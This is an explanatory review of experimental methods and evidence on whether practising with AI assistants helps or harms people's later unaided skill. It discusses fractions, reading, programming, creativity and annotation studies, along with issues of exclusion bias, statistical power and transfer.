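In their chapter in Anderson's collection, Newell and Rosenbloom warned that a curve of response times means little unless you also know how accurate people were, since people can often go faster by making more mistakes. Similarly, if people take 20 seconds over each email at the start and 60 seconds at the end, higher accuracy may show only that they have become more careful. When the AI is removed, some people may slow down to compensate while others keep the pace it had made possible, so people with the same skill could get different scores. Researchers should therefore report time alongside accuracy.

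Less obviously, the estimated learning rate can depend on which stretch of practice the researcher fits. Lee and colleagues refitted a factor model to 26 data sets from educational software, with 1.3 million attempts by about 7,000 students. In the 20 data sets that allowed the comparison, using only each student's first ten attempts at a skill raised the median learning rate from 0.088 to 0.126. They also split nine data sets into short and long runs of practice. In one, on fractions, the rate was 0.142 in runs of up to ten attempts and practically zero in longer runs.

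This may be partly because learning curves flatten out, so a straight line through early practice is steeper than one through later practice. The software may also contribute. Many tutoring programs move students on once they have mastered a skill, so the long runs come disproportionately from struggling students. Lee and colleagues don't try to decide how much each explanation contributes.

In an AI experiment, it can therefore mislead to compare the slope over emails 1 to 12, done with the AI, with the slope over emails 13 to 24, done alone. The later slope would probably be shallower even if the AI made no difference. Comparing the two groups over the same positions in the sequence avoids this problem, as does fixing the number of examples in advance instead of letting people stop when they feel ready.

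### Learning the task and learning the partner

So far we have treated h as constant, as if the AI were equally useful on the first email and the twelfth. But people who work with an AI also learn about the AI. They may notice that it flags every email that mentions a password, or that it's nearly always right about web addresses, and adjust how much they trust it. This makes them more accurate as long as they have that AI, but it may not help them at all when they work alone.

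In the model, learning the partner means that h grows with experience. Let it grow by k with every assisted example. The slope of the curve while the AI is present is then ga + k, and the curve alone can't show how much of the sum is ga. Each row below produces exactly the same assisted curve:

| Learning the task (ga) | Learning the partner (k) | First email, with AI | After 12 emails, with AI | After 12 emails, AI removed |
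|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 87% | 92% | 71% |
| 0 | 0.04 | 87% | 92% | 60% |
| −0.02 | 0.06 | 87% | 92% | 54% |

In the last row, people get worse at spotting phishing while their assisted scores improve.

This ambiguity matters in an early set of experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, labelling satellite photos, and identifying birds. Within each task, they randomly assigned people to work alone, with an AI, or with an AI plus short warnings about where it tended to fail, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Everyone judged 30 items in random order.

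The AI was a mock-up, which let the researchers control its mistakes. They told people it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of items overall. It got 95% of the 20 ordinary items right, but only 40% and 20% of two special groups of five.

For each of the nine combinations of task and condition, the researchers fitted a straight line to average accuracy over the 30 rounds. Two lines sloped significantly upwards, both for people who had the warnings. Their accuracy rose by 0.0062 per round for reviews (p = 0.020) and 0.0031 for birds (p = 0.035), or about 18 and 9 percentage points from the first round to the last. Cabrera and colleagues concluded that people with the warnings improved more quickly because they were learning when to override the AI.

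The improvement may well be real, and the random order rules out a systematic drift in difficulty. The claim that it was quicker is less certain. A significant slope in one group and a non-significant slope in another don't show that the slopes differ significantly, and the paper reports no direct test of that difference. For birds, the paper describes people with the warnings as improving at a similar rate to people with the AI alone. The researchers also chose this analysis after the fact and described it as exploratory.

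The slopes are even weaker evidence that people learned the task, because the AI was present in every round and nobody took an unaided test afterwards. In the reviews task, people without AI got about 56% right, barely better than chance. Someone who began by ignoring the AI and ended by copying it would go from 56% to 73% without getting any better at spotting fake reviews, and that 17-point gain is close to the whole fitted rise. In the same task, people who were given warnings didn't do significantly better on the items that carried one. Their advantage came from the ordinary items, on which the AI was nearly always right.

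The birds task gives some evidence that the two kinds of knowledge can vary separately. On the two woodpeckers that the AI confused, people who had the AI without warnings did worse than both people who had no AI and people who had the AI with warnings. People were assigned to groups at random, so the groups should have been about equally good at telling woodpeckers apart. They differed in whether they received the AI's advice and whether they knew to distrust it.

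The satellite task was too easy to show much learning, since people working alone already got about 90% right. Response times might have shown whether people were becoming more careful, but they were too erratic to use, probably because online workers take breaks mid-task. Ten more items at the end with the AI switched off would have been far more informative, because the results could have been compared with those of the group that worked alone throughout.

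Feedback on the correct answers teaches people about the task and the AI at the same time, which makes the two kinds of learning harder to separate. When someone finds out that an email was phishing, they learn something about phishing and also whether the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examines how often experiments give people this chance to learn, using 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. That meta-analysis had found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

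Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the correct answers during the main task. Three of those 10 tracked how participants' use of the AI changed over successive examples, and the other seven reported a single average. None of the 10 randomly assigned whether participants received feedback. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 examples with no practice beforehand. These studies therefore provide little evidence about learning curves of any kind.

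Berger and colleagues then compared "synergy", meaning the performance of the person and AI together minus that of the better one alone. They measured it with Hedges' g, a version of the effect size d that adjusts for small samples:

| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

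The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. Explanations were associated with clearly worse results when people never learned the correct answers, and perhaps with better results when they did. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the correct answers. That's plausible, since it's hard to spot the flaws in a fluent explanation for a wrong answer if you never learn that the answer was wrong.

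The evidence for it is thin, though. The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from 24 results in only four studies, and its interval includes zero. Studies that gave feedback may also have differed from the others in many other ways, although the direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers adjusted separately for a dozen other study characteristics. The researchers call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

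Synergy is also a measure of assisted performance, so even a firm result would not show what people could do alone. Feedback could raise synergy through ga, k or both. Berger and colleagues examined three data sets that tracked people from one example to the next. They found that people came to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals, so people seem to have been learning about their AI partner.

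Outside such experiments, people may be slow to learn even that. In *Principal Trait Analysis*, Ikram, Du and colleagues (2026) followed 171 students using a language-model tutor over a semester of programming assignments, and professional developers using coding agents over successive sessions. A language model scored each session for habits such as how much context people gave with their questions. Most of the students' habits barely changed, though their questions became somewhat more detailed. The developers' scores stayed flat or declined slightly.

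Ikram and colleagues offer two explanations: participants got no feedback on how well they were using the AI, or they had already reached the flat part of their learning curve. A third possibility is that the scores were too imprecise to show a change. On a five-point scale, the language model matched a human rater's score exactly only 26% to 33% of the time.

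## Comparing AI users with people who never had the AI

The most direct way to measure the carryover c is to have one group practise with the AI and another practise alone, then give everyone the same unaided test. The difference between the groups' average scores estimates c.

### What each step rules out

1. **A pretest.** Everyone does a few examples unaided before learning which group they are in. The scores show whether one group started out better, and they give researchers a fair basis for leaving out people who can't do the task at all.
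2. **Random assignment.** People who choose to use a chatbot may find the task harder, or care less about it, than people who don't. Leaving the choice to chance removes this bias.
3. **Practice on the same examples.** With the same feedback and other resources too, practice effects, tiredness and easier examples towards the end drop out of the comparison.
4. **The same unaided test.** The AI can't prop up anyone's score, and neither group gets easier questions.

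The comparison works only if the researchers treat the two groups alike in everything except the AI, which is harder than it sounds.

### Fractions with and without GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of roughly this kind, with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems in about 13 minutes. One group had the language model GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution in advance, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the right answer. The control group did the same 12 problems alone. Then the sidebar disappeared, and everyone did three more problems unaided. Participants saw the correct solution after a wrong answer and could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on getting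 answers right.

The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and the control group solved 74%, a d of −0.45 (95% confidence interval −0.69 to −0.22). The AI group also skipped more of them, 20% against 11%. (Liu and colleagues give slightly different figures on their project page, including a d of −0.42, and some reviews quote those.)

This first experiment had no pretest, so the researchers tried to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions by dropping anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. This was a serious problem because people in the AI group could reach 3 by copying, while people in the control group had to solve the problems themselves. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%).

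This is differential exclusion, in which researchers drop people after assignment based on something the treatment affects. Here it could explain most of the gap. Random assignment should have put about the same share of weak solvers in both groups. If 26% of the AI group would also have failed the hurdle alone, then about 44 of the 185 people who stayed in that group had no counterparts left in the control group. Suppose the AI had no effect on anyone. The other 141 would then solve 74% of the test problems, like the controls. If the 44 weak solvers solved 10%, the AI group would average 59%, close to the observed 57%. If they solved 20%, the average would be 61%. The difference in skipping could arise in the same way if those 44 people skipped about half of the test problems.

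Liu and colleagues ran a second, larger experiment to address this problem. The 667 participants first tried three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers excluded anyone who solved none or failed the attention check. This time the groups lost similar shares of people, 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. The control group also got a sidebar with worked solutions to the pretest problems. Everyone had already seen these solutions, so they added no information, but both groups now had a panel that disappeared before the test.

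After 11 practice problems, the AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group solved 77% (d = −0.20, interval −0.36 to −0.03). The gap had shrunk from 17 points to 6, much as one would expect if uneven exclusions had produced most of the earlier gap. Among people with perfect pretest scores, about 140 in each group, the AI group solved 78% and the control group 85%. So practising with the AI seems to have left people somewhat worse at these problems than practising alone.

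Some smaller differences between the groups remained. The instructions encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, and told the AI group they could ask for hints, answers or solutions. People with a sheet of workings in front of them may do better on the three test problems just because they have it. One of those problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared among the practice problems in both experiments. Someone who worked it out ten minutes earlier may remember it without being better at fractions.

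### The same design with reading

The third experiment used multiple-choice questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each question asked how the writer of one short text would respond to another. The 201 participants answered one question as a pretest, five for practice and three as the unaided test. During practice, the AI group had GPT-5 and the control group had a sidebar of reading tips. Both groups lost this help for the test.

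The AI group got 76% of the test questions right and the control group 89% (d = −0.42, −0.73 to −0.11). The AI group skipped 8% of questions and the control group 1%. Here the researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast. To check the effect of uneven exclusions, they removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group, which left 83 people in each group. The AI group's score was then 78%, against 89% for the control group.

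This difference is larger than the one in the second fractions experiment, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect of that size. A single pretest question is also a crude check that the two groups, of 85 and 83 people, read equally well.

### Giving up and getting it wrong

Liu and colleagues claim that after using AI, people perform worse alone and give up more readily. Their solve rate mixes the two effects because it counts a skipped problem as a wrong answer. *Persistence Study Results*, the web page of a volunteer project that reuses the fractions materials, therefore lists skips separately from accuracy on attempted problems. It doesn't estimate that accuracy for the original participants, but dividing their solve rate by the share of problems they attempted gives a rough figure.

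| Experiment and group | Solved | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions 1, AI | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| Fractions 1, control | 74% | 11% | 83% |
| Fractions 2, AI | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| Fractions 2, control | 77% | 7% | 83% |
| Reading, AI | 76% | 8% | 83% |
| Reading, control | 89% | 1% | 90% |

In all three experiments, wrong answers account for more of the gap between AI users and controls than skipped problems do. If AI users in the second fractions experiment had attempted as many problems as the controls and stayed 79% accurate on those they attempted, they would have solved about 73% of all the problems. Skipping accounts for about 2 percentage points of the 6-point gap, and wrong answers for the other 4. By the same calculation, skipping accounts for about 6 of the 17 points in the first fractions experiment and 6 of the 13 in the reading experiment.

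Reduced persistence is therefore at most a partial explanation. The direct evidence for it is also patchy. The uneven exclusions weaken the skip-rate evidence from the first experiment. In the second, the 3-point difference in skip rates could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The difference in the reading experiment is statistically clear, but it comes from about 20 skipped questions out of 255 in the AI group and 2 or 3 out of 249 in the control group. Removing two people lowered the AI group's skip rate from 8% to 6%.

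Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation "independent of ability", because wrong answers carried no penalty. This seems too strong. Someone who can't remember how to divide fractions has a good reason to skip a division problem, even with no penalty for guessing, and someone who has lost interest may type any number instead of pressing the skip button. Skips and wrong answers therefore both reflect a mix of skill and effort. If AI users mostly skipped problems that they would have got wrong, the last column of the table also overstates their accuracy.

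### Who asked for answers

At the end of the second fractions experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the AI. The pretest column below comes from subtracting each group's average change from its test score.

| Group | People | Pretest solved | Test solved | Test skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarifications | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
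| Didn't use the AI | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Control | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

This table can't establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints does none, though that may be true. The people in the third row, who had the AI but ignored it, worked largely alone, as the control group did. (The chat logs contain no messages from 84% of them.) Yet they beat the controls by 12 points. An AI they didn't use can hardly have taught them, so they were probably keener or better at fractions to begin with. If keener people tended not to use the AI, those who did use it were less keen on average, which partly explains the 65% in the first row.

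The similar pretest scores don't rule this out. The pretest had three easy problems, and the non-users and controls scored nearly the same on it but differed by 12 points on the test. The fall from 76% to 65% also doesn't mean that those people lost skill, because the pretest problems took one step each and two of the three test problems took several.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) has a category for studies like this one, in which researchers randomize access to the AI but only observe how people use it, and it puts the next experiment in the same category. In both experiments, only the comparison between everyone who was offered the AI and everyone who wasn't is randomized.

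### Developers and an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), the study of 52 software developers from the opening section, used tasks closer to real work. All the developers wrote Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. They all then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which covered debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library, but not writing code.

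Since nobody knew Trio, the researchers replaced a pretest on it with a short coding task without AI and five questions on this general style of programming. The groups were similar but not identical. Six people in the control group got all five questions right, compared with three in the AI group, while the AI group was faster on the coding task (6.5 minutes against 8). Adjusting for speed on that task barely changed the result.

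The quiz scores given earlier, about 50% with AI and 67% without (d = 0.74), are approximate, since the reported difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points, not 17. With 26 people in each group, the 95% interval around d runs from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance. All of them completed the second task. Four people in the control group ran out of time before completing it, yet the control group still scored higher on the quiz.

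In the screen recordings, the typical developer in the control group ran into three errors and the typical AI user ran into one, which may explain the difference in quiz scores. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, for example calling a function without waiting for its result, and the quiz tested the same ideas. The difference in scores was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned by running into errors and fixing them. That's plausible, and it would fit the motor-skill experiments in which people who got constant feedback seemed not to learn to notice their own mistakes. But the researchers didn't vary the number of errors experimentally, and they hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

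People assigned to the no-AI group in an online experiment may use AI anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of that group did. In the second, the researchers gave stricter instructions, but about 25% still used AI, some of them during the quiz. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Covert AI use during practice makes the two groups more alike and hides a real effect. If people use AI during the test, their scores no longer measure unaided performance. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use other tools, and participants could have pasted a fraction problem into a chatbot in seconds. It's hard to say which way this would bias their results, because either group could have cheated on the test.

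From the recordings, Shen and Tamkin also sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | Quiz score | Time on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
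| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Scores differ strikingly between the groups, but the groups are tiny and people chose their own patterns of AI use. The four who scored 24% also took the longest, so perhaps they relied on the AI because they found the tasks hardest. Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, also says in its summary that this part of the analysis doesn't establish cause and effect. Even on a generous reading, the table offers little sign that AI taught people more than working alone would have. The seven developers who asked only conceptual questions did about as well as the control group, and only two people clearly did better.

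### Does sudden removal measure skill?

People who score low just after losing an AI may know as much as the control group but be annoyed, or need a few minutes to get used to working alone again. *Skinner's AI*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, argues that the researchers in the fractions experiments trained people to expect instant answers, took the answers away, and then mistook the effects of withdrawal for reduced ability. Riva and colleagues raise the milder possibility that a drop right after removal partly reflects motivation or adaptation.

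Liu and colleagues' view is closer to their critic's than the blog post's tone suggests. One of their explanations is that unaided work feels like more effort after ten minutes of quick answers. If a chatbot fails in the middle of a job, it matters little to the employer whether the worker is less skilled or just fed up, but the difference matters a great deal when judging whether people learned less.

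Some evidence suggests that losing the AI can reduce motivation. Fortune (2025) reported on experiments in which some people did one work task with ChatGPT and a second without it, while others did both alone. Motivation dipped among those who had used ChatGPT, and the researchers thought that using it had made people feel less in charge of their work. In the fractions experiments, people had little reason to keep trying if their motivation dipped, since their pay didn't depend on their answers. They knew that the AI would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones.

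The matched sidebar in the second fractions experiment shows that a change of screen can't explain the gap, but this answers only part of the objection. Losing three worked solutions that you have already read is very different from losing a machine that answers every question. The skip rates are more informative, because frustrated people would presumably skip more problems, and skipping accounted for only a third of that gap. Still, frustration can also make people careless, and a three-problem test is too short to show whether the gap fades as people adjust.

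Irritation at losing the AI is a less likely explanation for the developers' quiz results. According to Anthropic, the developers knew beforehand that there would be a quiz. The quiz also differed in form from the programming tasks, so nobody lost a tool halfway through one. Afterwards, some AI users said that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. These comments seem to reflect weaker learning rather than irritation.

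Another fractions experiment, with 704 people, comes closest to a direct test. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) told people in advance that the test would be unaided. Those who had practised with an AI scored 0.62 out of 1, and those who had practised alone scored 0.65, which was not a significant difference. The warning may have helped, but the assistant was also different. It offered guidance on how to approach a problem and gave complete answers only when someone explicitly asked for them, so people may have lost less because they had practised more.

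Maier and colleagues also randomly gave some AI users feedback on how heavily they were relying on the assistant. Those who got it asked for fewer complete answers, and their odds of solving a test problem were about 1.5 times those of AI users without the feedback. Both groups lost the AI at the same point, so losing it can't by itself explain the difference. What they did during practice, or how the feedback affected their motivation, must have mattered.

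Two experiments that rewarded correct answers found no loss of accuracy. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people work out the order of six objects from a set of clues. The experiment included a pretest, a no-AI group, breaks between phases and a small payment for each correct solution. During the middle phase, people in the two AI groups could exchange a fraction of a point for an object's position. Accuracy on the final unaided puzzles was practically the same in all groups (p = 0.91). The AI group offered help for the smaller fraction took longer over each puzzle, 112 seconds against 92 for the no-AI group. Slower work may mean less skill, but it doesn't suggest that people gave up sooner. However, 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did, which would dilute any effect.

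The other experiment comes from a review of the evidence, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). Franco and colleagues gave 572 students a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes of practice questions, with either ChatGPT or only a web browser. On an unaided exam that rewarded good scores, students with unrestricted ChatGPT scored 0.04 standard deviations higher than the browser group, and students who also got advice on using it to learn scored 0.12 lower. Neither difference was significant, even though the ChatGPT users attempted fewer practice questions.

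So the gap tends to be small or absent where people expected the test or had a reason to try hard, with the developers as the main exception. This suggests that frustration or low effort contributed to the fractions result, but doesn't prove it, because the tasks and assistants also differed. A better test would keep the assistant the same and randomly decide which AI users get a warning, a payment for correct answers, or a few unscored problems before the test. If the gap remained in all three cases, frustration would be a poor explanation.

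### How many people an experiment needs

Several of these experiments found no significant difference. The strength of that evidence depends on their statistical power, the probability of finding a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

The sample this takes is easy to work out. With n people in each group, the standard error of d is about √(2 ÷ n). For a result to be significant at the usual 5% level, the estimated d must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary from one experiment to the next, so to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true d has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in total. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n) and solving for n gives

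n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d², or about 16 ÷ d².

| Experiment | Effect found (d, ignoring sign) | People needed per group | People in the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions 2 | 0.20 | 390 | 308 and 277 |
| Reading | 0.42 | 89 | 85 and 83 |
| Fractions 1 | 0.45 | 77 | 185 and 120 |
| Programming library | 0.74 | 29 | 26 and 26 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Even the second fractions experiment, the largest of the four, was too small to reliably detect an effect of the size it found. If the true d is 0.20, an exact repeat would have about a 68% chance of a significant result, so about one repeat in three would appear to contradict the original.

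Small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With 26 people per group, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.56 to be significant. If practicing with AI lowered developers' scores by only 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would detect the effect about 10% of the time, and the measured effect would then be nearly three times too large. Shen and Tamkin allowed for this risk when they planned the main study. Their last pilot, with 20 people, had produced a d of 1.7 on the quiz, and they assumed half of that, 0.85. The effect in the main study was slightly smaller still. The same pilot had also found that AI made people much faster (d = 1.11), but that result was not significant in the main study. The quiz effect may shrink further if someone repeats the experiment with a few hundred developers, but its confidence interval starts at 0.2, so the true effect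 is unlikely to be zero.

The experiments that found no difference could have missed a small one. With about 40 people per group, Wu and colleagues had 80% power only for effects of about d = 0.6 or more, so their result is no evidence against an effect as large as the one in the earlier fractions experiment. The Esperanto experiment had about 190 students per group, if the groups were equal in size, which gives the same power for a d of about 0.29. Its result makes a large loss unlikely in that setting but does not rule out a small one. The 3-point difference that Maier and colleagues found is compatible both with no effect and with the 6-point difference in the fractions experiment.

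Sample size doesn't explain every difference between studies, though. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. If both this result and the one for fractions are real, AI practice can help or harm unaided performance depending on the task, the assistant or how people use it.

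A good pretest is an easy way to reduce the sample a study needs. If pretest scores correlate with final scores at r, adjusting for them removes a share r² of the variation in final scores between people, and the required sample shrinks by the same share. At a correlation of 0.7, detecting a d of 0.2 takes about 200 people per group instead of 390. Three easy fraction problems are unlikely to correlate that well with final scores, because most people score near the top on them.

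## Transfer to new examples and new tasks

An unaided test can measure memory of the practice examples, skill on new ones, or both, depending on its questions. Suppose half the emails in the final test of the invented phishing experiment had already come up during practice. The chatbot users remember many of the chatbot's verdicts and get 82% of these emails right, against 74% for the people who practised alone. On the new emails they get 66% right, against 72%. Practising with the chatbot helped people remember verdicts but prepared them less well for emails they hadn't seen. Over the whole test the scores are 74% and 73%, so the practice seems to have made no difference if only the overall scores are compared.

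Only the new emails test transfer, and a test can move much further from practice than that:

| What changes at the test | Example | What a right answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same fake bank email comes back | The person remembers the verdict |
| The item | A new fake delivery email has the same flaw in the sender's address | The person can spot that cue |
| The kind of task | A text message from a "bank" links to a lookalike website | The person has a more general idea of how to check who is writing |
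| The setting | A fake invoice arrives in a busy work inbox | The person thinks of checking without a prompt |

A person can succeed on new examples and still fail on a new task. Someone who has learned to check the part of an email address after the @ sign can catch a new fake email, but this skill doesn't help with text messages, which have no such address. Someone who judges every text message correctly in an experiment may still pay a fake invoice at work, because nobody there has told them to look for fraud.

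*When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) lists nine ways in which a test can differ from practice. Three concern the skill itself: how general it is, whether the test measures speed or accuracy, and whether people have to think of using the skill themselves. The other six concern the circumstances: subject, place, delay, purpose, social situation and medium. Psychologists had argued for a century about whether far transfer happens, and Barnett and Ceci think this was largely because they were comparing studies that differed in these ways. They consider it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, and it is equally misguided to ask whether practice with AI "transfers" without saying to what.

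*Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, divides the process into three steps. People have to recognise that something they know is relevant, recall it, and apply it. In one experiment it describes, students successfully used what they had learned about bat wings to answer questions about a new aeroplane design. In another, practice on one idea from a textbook section on evolution didn't help students with a different idea from the same section, so a shared topic doesn't guarantee transfer. In most of the AI experiments described so far, participants knew from the instructions that they were looking for phishing or solving fractions, so they didn't have to recognise for themselves which knowledge was relevant.

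### Questions about the task people have just done

Some unaided tests use the same problem that people have just solved with AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 adults in Argentina replied to an email from an imaginary boss. The email described a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria, and came with a report containing text, a figure and a table. Participants had to diagnose the problem and propose a solution. About half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

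Immediately afterwards, everyone answered three questions without the assistant, and their pay depended partly on their answers. The first was from the boss, who hadn't yet read the email and wanted to know the root cause of the problem. The other two were multiple choice, one about the figure and one about a fact from the task.

| Effect of access to AI | Less educated participants | More educated participants |
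|---|---|---|
| On the task, with AI | +1.242 SD | +0.834 SD |
| On the follow-up, without AI | +0.171 SD | +0.071 SD (not significant) |

The gain on the follow-up came entirely from the question about the root cause. AI users did no better than the control group on the multiple-choice questions. The experiment also does not show that less educated people kept more of their gain, since the difference between the two follow-up effects could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40).

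Cruces and colleagues write that some of the gains "carry over" but deliberately avoid the word "learning", because participants never did a new unaided task that needed the same skills and the follow-up came straight after the task. This caution is justified. The assistant made people much more likely to find the root cause, and someone who has just sent their boss the right diagnosis can repeat it a minute later. People in the control group who had misdiagnosed the problem probably repeated their mistake. The AI users may therefore have remembered the answer without getting better at diagnosing problems, which would also explain why they did no better on the multiple-choice questions.

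For the same reason, the follow-up is weak evidence that people did more than delegate the task. Cruces and colleagues argue that the gains didn't come purely from delegation, because AI users did no worse than the control group once the assistant was gone. But someone who let the assistant do all the work and read its answer before sending it could also name the root cause.

An exploratory analysis comes closer to separating these cases by dividing the AI users according to how much of the task they asked the assistant to help with and how long they spent on it. Among those who asked for a lot of help, slower and faster workers got nearly the same task scores. But on the follow-up, the slower workers scored 0.73 SD above people who had used little help and little time, while the faster workers scored only 0.07 SD above them. People who had spent a long time with little help also did well.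 Follow-up performance may therefore have depended on how long people spent with the report, regardless of whether they or the assistant wrote the reply. The pattern held after adjustment for education, age, gender, employment and work experience, but participants chose their own pace, and those who worked slowly may simply have cared more.

The researchers could have tested near transfer with the materials they had. They had written three versions of the task with the same structure, set in a cafeteria, a food delivery service and an appliance store, but each participant saw only one. Having everyone then do a second version unaided would have shown whether AI users could diagnose a new problem. The control group took 10 to 11 minutes on the task, so a second version would have lengthened the 21-minute session by about half.

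### New puzzles and new objects

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) used new items in the unaided test. In one of its two experiments, 640 people had a minute per puzzle to find a word that goes with three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". Everyone did three puzzles for practice, played the video game Snake for a minute, and then did two new puzzles alone.

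During practice, one group worked without help, another saw an answer from the language model GPT-4o, and a third saw guidance from the same model that listed associations for each of the three words but didn't give the answer. Participants weren't told whether their answers were right.

On the new puzzles, the guidance group scored 10.6 percentage points lower than the group without help (95% interval 2.7 to 18.6 points lower). The answer group did not differ significantly from either of the others, though a moderate effect of receiving answers remains possible.

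The interval for the guidance group is probably a little too narrow. Judging by the reported statistics, the analysis treated each person's two test puzzles as independent, although someone who solves one is more likely to solve the other. If a person's two results correlated at 0.3, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 19.7 points. It would include zero only if the correlation reached almost 0.8, which is unlikely for two short puzzles, so the drop is probably real.

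It is much less clear that the drop reflects lost or missed learning. Knowing that "book" solves one puzzle does not help with the next, so the answer group had little to learn. The guidance group saw a reusable method, listing associations for each word, but had only a few minutes to learn it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the extra material may have interfered with sudden insight. They also acknowledge that the guidance was longer than the answers, and that reading it may have tired people or made them more dependent on help. Tiredness would lower scores a minute later without affecting people's ability to solve word puzzles the next day.

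Kumar and colleagues' other experiment suggests that people can transfer a method and do worse because of it. In it, 460 people thought of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tire or a bottle. While practicing with three objects, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, some saw seven strategies for coming up with ideas, and some saw neither. Everyone then had two minutes to think of uses for a new object without help.

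The people who had seen strategies came up with about as many ideas as the group without help, but their ideas were less original (p = 0.009) and more like one another (p = 0.017). Their new ideas also tended to resemble their practice ideas, though this result was not quite significant (p = 0.052). Kumar and colleagues think people may have applied the same strategies to each object and so found similar uses. The people who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from the group without help on any of these measures.

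A language model trained on human ratings scored the ideas for originality. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at more than 0.88 for the five objects in the experiment, so the scoring is unlikely to explain the result. The fixed list of strategies is a bigger limitation. Unlike users of an ordinary chatbot, participants couldn't ask what a strategy meant or how to apply it to a bottle.

### New videos after weeks of AI help

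People may not learn or unlearn much in minutes of practice. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) followed 78 professional annotators for several weeks. They drew boxes around every face in 30-second videos so that software could blur the faces. Each video took up to about an hour, and a face missed in a single frame could reveal someone's identity.

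The annotators first labelled 24 videos over two to three weeks. One group worked by hand, and the other two corrected boxes an AI had drawn around faces. For one of these groups, a "restrained" AI drew only high-confidence boxes, so it made few false detections but missed more faces. For the other, a "zealous" AI also drew low-confidence boxes, so it missed fewer faces but left more false boxes for the annotators to delete. All three groups then labelled 12 new videos by hand. These videos were similar to the earlier ones, so this tested near transfer, but it did so in the annotators' actual jobs.

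| Group | Time per video in the first part | Second part, all by hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1.05 hours | Baseline |
| Restrained AI | 0.91 hours | Slower than both other groups |
| Zealous AI | 0.73 hours | About as fast as the baseline |

Most of the slowdown in the restrained-AI group came from the less experienced annotators. The more experienced ones kept up their speed but found a smaller share of the faces than experienced annotators who had used the zealous AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that people had come to accept the restrained AI's omissions. If so, the annotators carried over a standard of thoroughness rather than a skill. A chatbot that flagged only the most obvious phishing could likewise leave its users not wary enough of the rest.

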